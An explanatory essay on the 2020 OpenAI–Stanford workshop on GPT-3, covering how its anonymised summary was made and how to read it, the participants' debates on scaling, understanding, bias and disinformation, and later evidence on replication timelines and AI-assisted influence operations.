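# The 2020 OpenAI–Stanford Workshop on Large Language Models, and What Closed Workshops Do for Research Norms

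## What was the October 2020 workshop, and how was it reported?

On 14 October 2020, researchers from the AI company OpenAI, Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) and other universities met to discuss GPT-3, a large language model that OpenAI had introduced a few months earlier. A large language model is a neural network trained on a great deal of text to predict the next piece of text. The meeting was a closed workshop, meaning that it was invitation-only and its discussion was not public, though a summary could be published afterwards. Tamkin, Brundage and two colleagues published one in February 2021, titled *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models*. It describes the discussion without naming any speakers and ends with ten research questions.

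The workshop was an early attempt by a company and outside academics to discuss research norms for large language models. A research norm is a shared expectation, not backed by law, about how people do, publish or release research. Almost everything outsiders know about the workshop comes from the summary and a shorter article on HAI's website, so it matters how the authors put the summary together and how far readers can rely on its wording.

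### GPT-3 and the decision to withhold its weights

GPT-3 was a much larger version of GPT-2, a model OpenAI had announced in February 2019. Model size is usually measured in parameters, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and learned from 40 gigabytes of text. GPT-3 had 175 billion, about 117 times as many, and learned from 570 gigabytes, about 14 times as much. Tamkin and colleagues call GPT-3 the largest "publicly-disclosed dense language model" of its time. Both qualifiers narrow the claim. Another company could have had a bigger model that it kept private, and the claim excludes sparse models, which use only some of their parameters at a time, whereas dense models use all of them on every piece of text.

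GPT-3's ability to pick up a task from a few examples struck people more than its size did. Developers at the time commonly trained a model on general text and then fine-tuned it, which meant training it again on a large set of examples for one particular job. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) showed that GPT-3 could often do without fine-tuning. A user who wanted a translation could type a few English phrases, each followed by its French equivalent, and then a new English phrase, and the model would continue the pattern by giving the French. The examples don't change the model's parameters, so whatever it "learns" from them lasts only while they remain in its input.

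Lynch (2021), in *How Large Language Models Will Transform Science, Society, and AI*, the article on HAI's website, noted that GPT-3 beat specially trained models on some tasks and fell short of them on others, and that GPT-2 had mostly lacked the ability to take on a new task from a few typed lines. This ability made it harder to decide how to release GPT-3, because a developer cannot list in advance all the applications that users might create this way, including harmful ones.

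OpenAI had already faced a version of this problem in 2019, when it announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* but withheld the full model, citing concerns about malicious use. It released a much smaller model as "an experiment in responsible disclosure", followed by larger versions. By the time of its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, OpenAI had moved from a model with 124 million parameters to one with 774 million. It planned to release the largest within months unless evidence from its partners, or misuse, gave it reason not to. This "staged release" was meant to give people time to study each version before the next one arrived. OpenAI later told a US government agency that it had released the full weights (the trained parameters) because it had seen no significant misuse. In 2019 the company also co-hosted a discussion of publication norms with the Partnership on AI,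 a nonprofit whose members include companies, universities and civil-society groups, so a private conversation about how to release language models was not a new idea in October 2020.

With GPT-3 the company changed its approach. It offered API access: the model stayed on OpenAI's own servers, and approved users sent it text and received text back. When it launched the service in June, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not releasing the weights:

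- Selling access would help to pay for its research, safety and policy work.
- The models were so large and expensive to run that few organisations apart from big companies could have used the weights anyway.
- A developer that runs the model itself can respond to misuse.

The third reason bears most on research norms. A developer that discovers a problem after release can cut off an API customer, but it can't stop people from using model weights they have already downloaded. OpenAI reviewed each application before it went live, asking among other things how open-ended it was and who would use it. It also promised to end access for uses such as harassment, spam and astroturfing (faking grassroots support). These controls are advantages, but the API wasn't purely a safety measure, since OpenAI listed its commercial motive first.

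The arrangement also limited outside research. On 18 September 2020, less than four weeks before the workshop, OpenAI wrote that its academic access programme was starting with "a very limited number of researchers" and already had tens of thousands of applicants. Most academics who wanted to test GPT-3 themselves were still waiting. The policy also lasted for years. Willison (2025) quotes Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, describing a planned open language model as the company's first since GPT-2.

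### Who met, and who called the meeting

Tamkin and colleagues list the participants' fields as computer science, linguistics, philosophy, political science, communications and cyber policy, "and more". The two main questions for discussion were what technical capabilities and limitations large language models have, and how their widespread use would affect society.

Accounts differ on who convened the meeting. Lynch writes that HAI did. The trade publication BigDATAwire, in *AI Experts Discuss Implications of GPT-3* (2021), described it as "helmed by OpenAI in partnership with" HAI. Tamkin and colleagues write only that researchers from the various institutions "convened".

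HAI's version is probably more reliable, because HAI was one of the two institutions involved and its article credits Tamkin and Ganguli, who co-wrote the summary, as contributors. BigDATAwire, an outside publication, wrote nearly three weeks after the summary appeared and gave no source for its description. HAI's article does contain small errors (it dates GPT-3's unveiling to July 2020, although the paper came out in May and the API in June), but HAI is less likely to be wrong about whether it convened the workshop. The two versions may also differ less than they seem to, because HAI could have sent the invitations while OpenAI had a large say in the agenda. The question matters because whoever drew up the guest list decided which critics of OpenAI attended.

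The guest list remains private. BigDATAwire reported in February 2021 that the public did not know who had taken part beyond the two named institutions. No participant is known to have since said publicly that they attended, though one may well have done so. The summary's four authors very likely attended, since they describe the discussion in detail, but writing the summary does not confirm that they were there.

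### What the Chatham House Rule permits and forbids

This reticence is due to the Chatham House Rule, named after the international affairs institute in London. Tamkin and colleagues call it "Chatham House Rules", although there is only one rule. It dates from 1927, and the institute refined it in 1992 and 2002, according to an archived Wikipedia article, *Chatham House Rule*. Under the current wording on the institute's website, participants "are free to use the information received" but may not reveal the identity or affiliation of the speakers or of anyone else present.

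For example, one participant called GPT-3 "completely alien" and said it was the first system for which it was not a stupid question to ask whether it was artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine with the broad intellectual range of a person. Anyone in the room could repeat that remark in a lecture, print it, as Tamkin and colleagues did, design an experiment to test it, or, if they worked at OpenAI, act on it there, as long as they did not reveal who had made it.

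They also could not reveal whether the speaker worked for OpenAI or for a university. The ban on affiliations matters here because readers would judge the remark differently if it came from an employee of the company selling access to GPT-3 than if it came from a sceptical linguist with nothing to sell.

The ban also covers hints. The Ammonia Energy Association's *Chatham House Rule AEA Annual Conference 2024* (2024), a question-and-answer sheet for attendees, explains that nobody should do anything to identify a speaker "either explicitly or implicitly". If only one political scientist came to the workshop, attributing a remark to "a political scientist" would identify the speaker to anyone who knew the guest list. Tamkin and colleagues avoid this by listing the disciplines once, at the start, without attaching them to particular views. The same sheet rules out publishing a list of participants,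 which would identify even those who did not speak.

The Rule does not directly address people who name themselves. Since it exists to protect participants, someone who gives up their own protection would seem to do no harm, as long as they do not expose anyone else.

Chatham House treats "off the record" as a stricter option than the Rule, for meetings where the Rule does not protect participants enough, though people often confuse the two. Participants in an off-the-record meeting may not reveal what anyone said, even without naming the speaker. If the workshop had been off the record, Tamkin and colleagues could not have published their summary. Supporters of the Rule usually argue that it lets people voice opinions their employers may not share while still allowing the ideas to circulate.

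### How the summary was made

The summary appeared on 4 February 2021, sixteen weeks after the meeting. Two of its four authors, Brundage and Clark, did the work while at OpenAI. Clark's listed affiliation is the AI Index, a Stanford project that tracks data on AI, with a note that he was at OpenAI at the time. He also co-wrote the GPT-3 paper, which has 31 authors. Tamkin and Ganguli were at Stanford, where Ganguli was HAI's founding research director before moving to the AI company Anthropic.

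Half the authors worked for OpenAI, whose product was under discussion, which is a reason for some caution. But the summary does not read like advertising. It includes criticism from participants who questioned how OpenAI decided who could use GPT-3, and from others who thought OpenAI should not be the one to decide which biases to correct. A company trying to flatter itself would have cut both. It is harder to judge what the authors left out, since there is no public transcript to compare with the summary. The Rule provides a modest check, because any participant who thought the summary unfair was free to publish a different account, as long as it named nobody.

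The paper is organized by theme, so it reveals little about the order in which people spoke or who was answering whom. It doesn't give the number of participants or any vote counts. It uses links in the text instead of a reference list, which is convenient but makes a source harder to find if its link stops working.

Two footnotes deal with events after the meeting. One mentions DALL-E, a model that generates images from written descriptions, which OpenAI released soon after the workshop. The other cites *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), a paper presented at a conference in March 2021. *Stochastic Parrots* asked whether language models could be too big, and urged researchers to weigh environmental and financial costs first, document their training data carefully, and explore alternatives to ever larger models. Neither footnote is evidence of what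 the workshop discussed, so the citation doesn't show that anyone raised the paper's arguments in October.

### Reading "one participant", "several" and "widely agreed"

Because the summary has no names or numbers, readers have to rely on words like "one" and "several" to judge how many people held a view. According to the summary, one person said, in another anonymous remark, that the growth of the models' abilities with size felt like a law of physics, and several participants expected the trend to continue.

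When a remark is attributed to "one participant", at least one person made it, but the others may have agreed, disagreed or had no view. Ten remarks attributed this way could have come from as few as one person or as many as ten.

Readers can't tell what proportion of the participants "several" refers to, because nobody outside the workshop knows how many people attended. It could mean five people out of eight, which is a majority, or five out of fifty, which is a small minority.

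"Widely agreed" is the strongest of the three phrases, and it records Tamkin and colleagues' impression of the room. With no vote to report, they had to judge agreement from what people said and perhaps from the lack of objections, and people stay quiet for many reasons. They use the phrase for the view that those "on the cutting edge" should use their position to set norms responsibly, but it doesn't show how agreement divided between the company and the universities. If the university researchers shared that view, outsiders were asking OpenAI to take the lead. If the support came mainly from OpenAI's own staff, it was closer to a company endorsing its own role.

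The paper's verbs do seem carefully chosen. Just before that passage, it says participants "suggested" that developers might have a lead of only six to nine months before others could reproduce their results. A suggestion is weaker than wide agreement, and the estimate could have come from two or three people.

Later accounts lost the distinction. BigDATAwire reported that participants "agreed" the lead would last a few months at most, and turned a remark about developers in general into one about OpenAI. IndiaAI, an Indian government website that drew on another outlet's coverage, went further and said the paper recommended stringent action against bias. The paper contains no such recommendation. It reports what participants discussed and does not propose a programme of its own.

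HAI's own article is the most puzzling case. Lynch writes that participants "agreed" that GPT-3 was "edging closer" to general intelligence. The summary records a range of views about what intelligence and understanding would require, but no such agreement. Two of the summary's authors contributed to the article, which makes the discrepancy harder to explain as a misreading than if an outside journalist had written it alone. Perhaps they remembered a consensus that the summary left out, or perhaps the shorter format encouraged looser wording. The second seems likelier, since a detailed summary would probably have included a consensus on so striking a point. The summary is the safer guide where the two accounts conflict.

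## What did the participants agree on, dispute and leave open?

The participants agreed more about the future of language models than about GPT-3 itself. Tamkin and colleagues record no one openly disputing that larger models would do more. Participants disagreed about whether GPT-3 understood anything, whether it would make propaganda cheaper, and who should decide which of its biases to correct.

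### Would bigger models keep improving?

GPT-3 worked in much the same way as GPT-2, so participants found it remarkable that extra size and data alone had produced its new abilities. One participant compared the stability and predictability of this growth in ability to a law of physics or thermodynamics. Those who expected the trend to continue thought models much larger than GPT-3 would be better at learning new skills from a few examples.

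The comparison had some basis in published work. Tamkin and colleagues link to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), which studied how a model's loss changes with its size. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. When data was plentiful, loss was proportional to N^−0.076, where N is roughly the number of parameters. Multiplying the parameters by ten therefore cut the loss by about 16%, whatever the model's starting size. Details of the network's design made little difference. The paper compares its scaling laws to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without tracking its molecules.

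But the participant was talking about capabilities, while the law describes loss. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* includes a warning that smooth improvement in loss may hide abrupt changes in what a model can do. Even if the law held exactly, nobody could use it alone to predict when a model will start to write working code. The trend also has to level off eventually, because some of what people write is unpredictable. The paper estimates that its formulas would break down at about a trillion parameters, six times the size of GPT-3, though this could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. Participants who expected progress to continue in "much larger" models may have been extrapolating past that point.

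Another participant compared building GPT-3 to running a particle accelerator because both need many kinds of specialist. Some run the experiments, some maintain the computers, some develop the algorithms, and others probe the model for bias, misuse and safety problems, which is called red-teaming.

Bender and colleagues objected to the whole pursuit of ever larger models. They argued that researchers could have used the time to develop methods that need less data and could serve more of the world's languages. This objection would stand even if the scaling trend continued indefinitely.

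### Did GPT-3 understand language?

Whether GPT-3 understood language depends on the test for understanding, and participants proposed several. The most demanding required intentionality (having thoughts or aims that are about something) or the ability to respond to requests in the real world. GPT-3 only produced text, so it would have failed the real-world test almost by definition.

Some thought it also failed easier tests, such as robustness to adversarial examples, which are inputs that cause an AI system to make mistakes a person wouldn't. Getting things "mostly right" might not be enough if a model does badly on rare but important inputs. A summary of the workshop paper in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics Report Volume 4* (2021) applied this point to healthcare, and suggested heavier penalties for the errors that matter most to people, since an ordinary accuracy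 score counts every error equally.

Another test concerned causation. Some participants argued that language models were bound to rely on "spurious correlations", patterns that hold in the training text without reflecting any cause. For example, a model might learn that reviews of a certain director's films are usually favourable, and then misclassify a hostile review as favourable.

One participant replied that models might learn about causes the way economists often do. Economists usually can't run experiments on whole economies, so they look for natural experiments, events that change one thing and leave the rest much as it was, such as a rise in the minimum wage on one side of a state border. The participant suggested that, with enough data, a language model could come across many such cases and learn causal relationships from them. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that models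 are bound to fail, since text can contain causal evidence. But it doesn't show that learning to predict the next word leads a model to use that evidence. A model would also need to learn which comparisons are fair, as economists do.

Other participants rejected the idea of a pass mark for understanding, because children and adults come to understand things gradually. One quoted a physicist who joked that he had only understood thermodynamics the third time he taught it. These participants thought it made more sense to ask how well GPT-3 understands a given subject than whether it understands at all.

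There was also a disagreement about meaning. One participant noted that linguists and philosophers debate whether expressions get their meaning from their relations to each other or from something outside language. If those relations are enough, a model could in principle learn meaning from text alone; otherwise, more text won't help. Bender and colleagues took the second position, arguing that a language model has no access to meaning because its training data contains only the form of language. They cited experiments in which removing misleading cues from language tests showed how far models had depended on them. They also warned that readers supply meaning and intention themselves when they see fluent text, so a convincing conversation is weak evidence of understanding.

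Finally, some participants doubted that the question mattered. A man who didn't speak French had recently won the French Scrabble championship, so people can perform very well at some tasks with little understanding. The example is a good one, but Scrabble requires players to know which words are valid, not what they mean. It is weaker evidence about tasks like advising a patient, where a misunderstanding could do harm. Whether understanding matters for performance probably varies by task.

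### Other kinds of data and better objectives

Participants largely agreed that multimodal models, which learn from images, sound or other data as well as text, would become more common and more capable. They were less sure what the extra data would add. Some said GPT-3 was already multimodal in a way, because its training text included tables and computer code. Others thought the main benefit would be faster learning. Lynch reports that some also wanted embodied models, which act in an environment, because people learn about cause and effect partly by handling things. No single sense seemed essential, since people differ in the senses they have and still use language.

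Participants discussed alignment, or how to match a model's objectives to human values. One pointed out that some language models treat all symbols as equally important, whereas people care much more about a wrong age than a misplaced preposition. Several others wanted developers to optimize for factual accuracy and robustness. Participants called for better algorithms for steering models, and for work across disciplines on what "human values" means when individuals and communities differ.

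### Who should have access, and who should set the norms?

One participant said that GPT-3 had a large "capability surface". It could summarize, chat, search, and write essays and code, and it accepted any text as input, so it was hard to anticipate all its uses and harder to make them all safe.

Participants recognized that the API made it easier for OpenAI to restrict use, but restricting access also reduces the number of people looking for faults. They asked who gets access and why, and how a developer could let a large community red-team a model. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute added that outsiders couldn't see how OpenAI handled requests for access or whom it turned down. Outsiders also couldn't tell which companies' products were built on such models, so someone harmed by a product might not know it used a language model.

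Suggestions for managing deployment included more computing power for universities and laws requiring disclosure when AI generates text. Participants generally agreed that measuring whether language models benefit society would be difficult but important.

The most consequential argument was about timing. If developers had a lead of only six to nine months, and their models would get easier to reproduce as technology advanced, the leaders should use the time to set norms for everyone else. For this to work, three things have to be true:

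1. The lead is short, but long enough to establish a norm.
2. The leading developers will use it for that purpose.
3. Those who catch up will follow the norms they find.

It is unclear when the six to nine months in the first premise began. If they began with the GPT-3 paper in May 2020, the lead would have run out between November 2020 and February 2021, the month the summary came out. If they began with the workshop, it would have run out between April and July 2021. A short lead makes the task more urgent but leaves less time for a norm to take hold.

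The second premise goes beyond what the participants agreed on. They widely agreed that the leaders *should* set norms responsibly, but that doesn't mean the leaders will. A company with a few months' lead has an obvious commercial reason to use that time to win customers.

The third premise looks the weakest, because EleutherAI, a volunteer collective, was already building a model similar to GPT-3 and meant to give it away. Its founders hoped to release the code and weights as soon as August 2021, according to VentureBeat's *Meet the people trying to replicate and open-source OpenAI's GPT-3*. In *Why Release a Large Language Model*, EleutherAI argued that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3's release came with the publication of the paper, which showed how simple such a model was to build. It also argued that a lead of about six months could not keep the technology from well-funded actors,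 and that putting models behind a commercial API had "many of the hallmarks of security theatre". EleutherAI expected the most dangerous 1% of actors to cause nearly all the harm, and those are presumably the people least likely to respect a norm.

These percentages are rhetorical, not measured, but the objection is serious because it turns the short lead into a reason *against* restricting access. EleutherAI did agree with OpenAI that some models should stay closed, though they disagreed about which ones. It would not have released a model with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what such a system might be capable of. This agreement leaves some hope for the third premise, at least among developers who worry about safety.

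### Would language models make disinformation cheaper?

GPT-3 could write false or misleading essays, tweets and news stories. One participant doubted that this added much risk, because photography and Photoshop had raised similar fears and society had become more aware of disinformation as a result. Human labour might also remain more cost-effective. Others disagreed, and thought automated text would be much cheaper than training and paying people to write it.

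Brown and colleagues had given a reason to side with the second group when they argued that many harmful uses of text depend on having people who can write well enough, and that a good model could remove this limit. Connor Leahy, a founder of EleutherAI, took the other side, telling VentureBeat that someone who wanted to spread extremist views would find it cheaper and easier to hire a troll farm (a group of people paid to post propaganda).

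Whether a model saves labor depends on how much of its output is usable. Suppose a worker can write ten good posts an hour or check sixty machine-written drafts. If one draft in ten is good enough, the worker gets six posts an hour, fewer than by writing them by hand. If half are good enough, the worker gets thirty. Neither side at the workshop is known to have offered figures like these, but participants agreed that someone should study the costs empirically.

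One participant raised the possibility that models could write highly persuasive text on any topic, which could make them worth using even if they cost more. Another thought platforms might become unable to recognize disinformation from its content and have to rely on metadata, such as when and where an account posts from. A third hoped GPT-3 would encourage the use of cryptography to authenticate media. This would help people confirm that material is genuine, whereas a disclosure law would do little to stop propagandists who already hide their identity.

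### How could developers reduce bias, and should they decide what counts?

GPT-3 exhibited racial, gender and religious biases. VentureBeat gives the example, from OpenAI's own findings, of the model placing "Islam" near words like "terrorism". Participants discussed nine remedies, which act at different stages:

- **Data:** change the initial training data, or tag it so that the model learns to distinguish between kinds of content.
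- **Training:** fine-tune the model on text with the desired properties, make it more "fact-aware", or use reinforcement learning with human feedback, in which people's judgements of its outputs guide further training.
- **Output:** use a second model to filter what the first one writes, or design prompts that draw on the model's own knowledge to improve its answers.
- **Testing:** run the model through larger sets of bias tests before deployment, or have trusted partners and a limited number of customers red-team it at scale.

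No participant considered any of these a complete solution. Human feedback raises the questions of who gives it and how a developer should choose them. Content filters can harm the groups they are meant to protect, for instance by blocking a slur that members of a minority have reclaimed. Bender and colleagues found the same problem in the data used to train another large model. Its developers had discarded every web page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, which would have reduced the influence of online spaces built by and for LGBTQ people.

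Changing the training data is also difficult when a model has many uses, because researchers usually analyse bias in a particular use. Wording that is offensive in a customer-service reply may be necessary in a history lesson. Tests for bias have limits too. Bender and colleagues pointed out that a tester has to know in advance which groups to check for, and that automated toxicity detectors can themselves be biased. One detector gave higher toxicity scores to sentences that merely mentioned marginalized groups.

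Some participants preferred to limit how people use the models. One thought it was critical to keep a human involved in generating text. Others wanted developers to avoid certain applications because some are much riskier than others. For example, detecting regular expressions (patterns of characters, like the format of a phone number) is far easier to do safely than managing a suicide hotline.

Participants also disagreed about who had the authority to decide which biases the technical remedies should address. One noted that all datasets are biased in some way, so the task is to address *harmful* biases, which requires legal or moral criteria. Another compared this to content moderation, where online platforms disagree about a lot but all accept the need to act against child pornography and egregious threats of violence. The "protected classes" in discrimination law could provide a similar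 starting point. But some participants argued that companies like OpenAI lacked the standing to make these decisions for society and should not try to.

This is a strong objection to a company choosing society's values on its own, but a company can't avoid the problem by doing nothing. An uncorrected model still reproduces the biases in its training data, and Bender and colleagues argue that keeping the status quo is also a political choice. The objection is also in tension with the wide agreement that leading developers should set norms. The two are compatible if companies set norms about procedure, such as testing a model before release, and leave contested questions of value to some other body, though the summary doesn't identify one.

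Participants asked which jobs language models should automate as well as which they could, because some work with text is enjoyable, like creative writing, and some is often traumatizing, like content moderation. One participant thought that leaving this decision to companies would probably cause harm. Participants also expected language models to change how students write essays and how teachers assess them. One suggested giving API access to groups from different parts of society to spot such changes early.

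### The ten research questions

Tamkin and colleagues did not sort their ten closing questions, but the questions call for different kinds of answer. Measurement could go a long way towards answering four of them:

- Why do language models improve so much with scale, and could knowing this help people build models that scale more efficiently?
- What are the limits of scaling? Will it lead to causal reasoning, symbolic manipulation, common sense and greater robustness, or will those need other techniques?
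- Which threats deserve the most attention, for example low-grade spam produced for profit or persuasive disinformation produced by states?
- How much money and skill would misuse require, compared with other ways of achieving the same ends?

The first also needs a theory to explain the measurements. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) offers one that uses two statistical properties of the text to predict how fast loss falls with more data.

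Three questions ask for an engineering method:

- How can researchers find the limits of what a model can do, and can they get models to ask for help, seek clarification or abstain when unsure?
- What architectures and algorithms would let models learn efficiently from varied data beyond text?
- What are the opportunities and trade-offs of different ways of steering a model's outputs towards human values?

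The question about steering is only partly technical. An engineer can compare how well two methods move a model towards a target, but someone still has to choose the target.

The remaining three depend mainly on values or institutions:

- How should developers allocate access, given the competing claims of security, replicability and fairness, and what tests would show that a model is safe or unsafe for a particular use?
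- What can universities do to develop guardrails for industry, including seeking enough funding to match the computing power that training such models requires?
- How can different disciplines work together to understand and manage bias in large datasets and in the models trained on them?

Tests can inform a decision about access, but they can't settle how much risk is acceptable or whether an outside researcher's need to replicate a result outweighs a security concern.

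BigDATAwire concluded that the meeting had produced "many urgent questions and very few answers". That is fair, though the participants did agree on what evidence they needed about disinformation. The ten questions leave out jobs, as well as whether anyone should build larger models at all, which Bender and colleagues asked.

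## How have its forecasts and questions held up?

The workshop's clearest forecast was that developers might have six to nine months before others could reproduce their results. DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google's parent, had a better model than GPT-3 within that time, but researchers who wanted a copy of GPT-3 to run on their own machines waited almost two years.

### How long did OpenAI's lead last?

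Both figures come from Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies by Ben Cottier on GPT-3 and eight similar models. Cottier counts from GPT-3's publication in May 2020. DeepMind finished its model, Gopher, in December 2020, seven months later and about two months after the workshop, but didn't publish its paper on Gopher until December 2021. When Tamkin and colleagues published the forecast in February 2021, it had already come true in one sense, though they probably had no way of knowing.

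Gopher was a rival to GPT-3, though, and not a copy. Cottier counts a model as a replication only if its developers train it from scratch with an identical architecture and its scores differ from the original's by no more than 2% on the same benchmarks. Meta's OPT-175B was the first to pass, in May 2022, and it only just did so, with accuracy about 2% lower on average across 14 benchmarks. Whether the forecast succeeded therefore depends on what "reproduce" means:

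| Meaning of "reproduce" | First case | Time since GPT-3's publication | Time since the workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another developer has a better model | Gopher, December 2020 | 7 months | 2 months |
| A close copy exists, and approved researchers can download it | OPT-175B, May 2022 | 23 months | 19 months |
| Anyone can download a clearly better model | None by mid-November 2022 | At least 29 months | At least 25 months |

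The relevant row depends on whose behaviour the participants hoped to influence. They had about two months to set norms for the largest companies and, for smaller groups, much longer than they expected. EleutherAI had hoped to release its version in August 2021 but had still not matched GPT-3 when Cottier finished writing in late 2022. Its GPT-NeoX-20B had about a ninth as many parameters. Cottier is 85% confident that no university group, independent collective or very small company built a publicly known model of GPT-3's class on its own in the two years after publication.

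Participants also correctly predicted that ordinary technical progress would make such models easier to copy. Rethink Priorities estimates that the computing for the final training run cost $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for OPT-175B. The GPT-3 estimate is uncertain, with a 90% range of $5 million to $33 million, but better chips alone could account for most of the drop.

Cottier's most useful finding for research norms is that publicity about GPT-3's abilities sped up the developers that followed OpenAI more than donated computing power or free software for training large models did. DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computers, but they did not know that such a model would be so useful or that making it larger would bring such predictable gains. Cottier guesses that if OpenAI had not published its papers on GPT-3 and scaling, another developer would have needed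 about six months to make either discovery, with a range of one to eighteen months.

This partly supports EleutherAI's argument that the paper revealed more than the weights would have. The argument holds best for the richest companies. For everyone else, the cost of computing was the main obstacle, and access to the weights would have removed it. Cottier warns that many of the estimates could be off by a factor of ten and rest on a few cases from one narrow field.

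By 2026 the gap had shrunk. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the lag by finding when a public closed model had first matched each open-weight model's score on a common index. On 3 December the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model was 177 days behind.

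The gap is wider in cybersecurity. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute measured a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used Epoch AI's cyber index and got a figure near the top of the four-to-seven-month range.

All of these studies measure how long it takes to match a model's score, which is easier than replicating the model. By that standard, six to nine months would now be too long an estimate for general ability and only slightly too long for cybersecurity. But the true gaps may be longer because, as Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. DeepMind did this with Gopher.

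### Are machines cheaper than people at writing propaganda?

The participants disagreed about this but agreed that someone should study it. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, quotes their disagreement as a reason for doing so. An influence operation is a covert or deceptive effort to sway the opinions of a target audience. Musser compares one that pays people to write social media posts with one that pays them to check posts drafted by a language model. The second is cheaper whenever

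(w/(αL) + IC) / p < w/L

where:

- **w** is the worker's hourly wage.
- **L** is the number of posts the worker can write in an hour, so w/L is the cost of a handwritten post.
- **α** is how many times faster the worker can check drafts than write posts.
- **IC** is the inference cost, the price of getting the model to produce one draft.
- **p** is the share of drafts that are usable, perhaps after a light edit.

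The bracket on the left is the cost of generating and checking one draft. Dividing by p accounts for the rejected drafts, which the operator also pays for.

Suppose a handwritten post costs $0.44, α is 4, a draft costs $0.01 to generate and half the drafts are usable. Checking a draft costs $0.44 / 4, or $0.11, so generating and checking it costs $0.12. The operator needs an average of two drafts for each usable post, which therefore costs $0.24, 45% less than a handwritten one. At these costs, the model saves money only if more than about 27% of its drafts are usable.

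The $0.44 is Musser's own average, based on press reports about Russian propaganda employers that suggested hourly wages of $1.41 to $9.53 and an hourly output of 5 to 25 posts. For α, Musser used a range of 2 to 10, based loosely on studies of programmers working with AI. Across 10,000 random combinations of these values, the model broke even on average when about 25% of its drafts were usable, with a plausible range of 12% to 51%. If 75% were usable, a campaign of 10 million posts would save about $3 million, or roughly two-thirds of its writing costs. Musser found only three countries (Serbia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey) whose known operations had posted more than that on Twitter between late 2018 and the end of 2021.

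Cheaper AI changes these results less than one might expect, because wages make up most of the cost. If drafts were free in the example, a usable post would still cost $0.22. Removing the human checker saves much more, cutting the cost to a few cents at most. Musser thought in 2023 that few operators would want to do this, except perhaps those who only hoped to drown out other conversations.

The calculation also tests OpenAI's argument that API access lets a developer stop misuse. Musser assumes that regaining access after losing an account takes an operator half an hour to two hours of a worker's time. If the only alternative is writing by hand, the developer would have to catch about 4% of outputs to make a model with 75% usable outputs not worth using. But if the operator can download a model with 70% usable outputs, monitoring can add at most about $740,000 to the cost of a 10-million-post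 campaign, because beyond that point the operator would switch to the downloaded model. API controls therefore become much less of a deterrent as open-weight models catch up.

Musser acknowledges the weaknesses of the analysis. The wage data are mostly Russian, nobody had measured α for propagandists, and the value of p is assumed. The model includes only the cost of producing content, which may be smaller than the cost of maintaining fake accounts and finding an audience. It also leaves out quality, so it probably understates the appeal of language models to people writing in a foreign language.

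Real operations don't publish their budgets, so field evidence is mostly about output. The most detailed case is DC Weekly, a fake American news site with ties to Russia. Until September 2023, its operators copied articles from other websites almost word for word. Then they began using AI to rewrite them, and stray notes left in the published text identified the model as GPT-3. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) found in *Generative propaganda* that daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level, even excluding a slow period just before the switch. In a survey experiment, the new articles were as persuasive as the old ones.

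The model discussed at the workshop was used in the DC Weekly propaganda campaign despite OpenAI's access controls. The case doesn't settle the participants' argument about cost, because it doesn't compare a machine with a paid writer. Before they used the model, DC Weekly's operators copied articles, which costs almost nothing. Wack and colleagues also can't rule out that something else, such as the number of staff, changed at the same time.

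Other evidence suggests that operators combine human labour with AI. A separate study with the same title, *Generative Propaganda* (2025), found that operators in India still paid people to post, because their labour was cheap, and used AI to vary the wording so that neither readers nor software would notice the repetition. An investigator at Alethea, a company that detects disinformation, told Axios in *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) that AI had lowered the cost of entry enough for many more firms to sell disinformation services.

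Some operators use models that nobody can monitor. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) examined French articles from Storm-1516, a pro-Russian operation, and concluded that they were AI-generated, most likely with models from Meta's open-weight Llama 3 family. Musser's analysis would predict this, although one operation isn't enough to tell how common the practice is.

The participants who expected automation to be cheaper seem to have been right about drafting text, but not necessarily about getting people to read and believe it. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) described two campaigns, probably run from China, that used ChatGPT to write comments and make images. Most of the posts received little or no response. OpenAI placed the campaigns in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, which rates how far an operation spreads beyond its own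 accounts.

A Russian operation that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 did much better and relied less on AI for its content. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI rated it Category 5, the highest rating for any operation it had disrupted. The operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America and used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors. Antoniuk adds in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) that much of the centre's published work seems to have been original research by local employees who did not know whom they were working for. Two campaigns and a research centre are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that the less successful operators were held back by something other than the difficulty of producing text.

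### What have people misused the models for?

One of the workshop's closing questions was whether to worry more about for-profit spam or state propaganda. OpenAI gave an early answer in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (March 2022), co-written by Miles Brundage, one of the four people who wrote up the workshop. The company had prepared mainly for misleading political content and malware. It had since stopped hundreds of people from misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, some of which it had not anticipated or had not expected to be common. Its examples were spam for dubious medical products and role-playing of racist fantasies.

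OpenAI had also guessed wrong about the form propaganda would take. It expected long misleading articles, so it limited the length of GPT-3's outputs. A pilot study then showed that the limits had little effect on violations of OpenAI's rules, and the company came to think that short posts used to amplify misleading content could be the greater risk.

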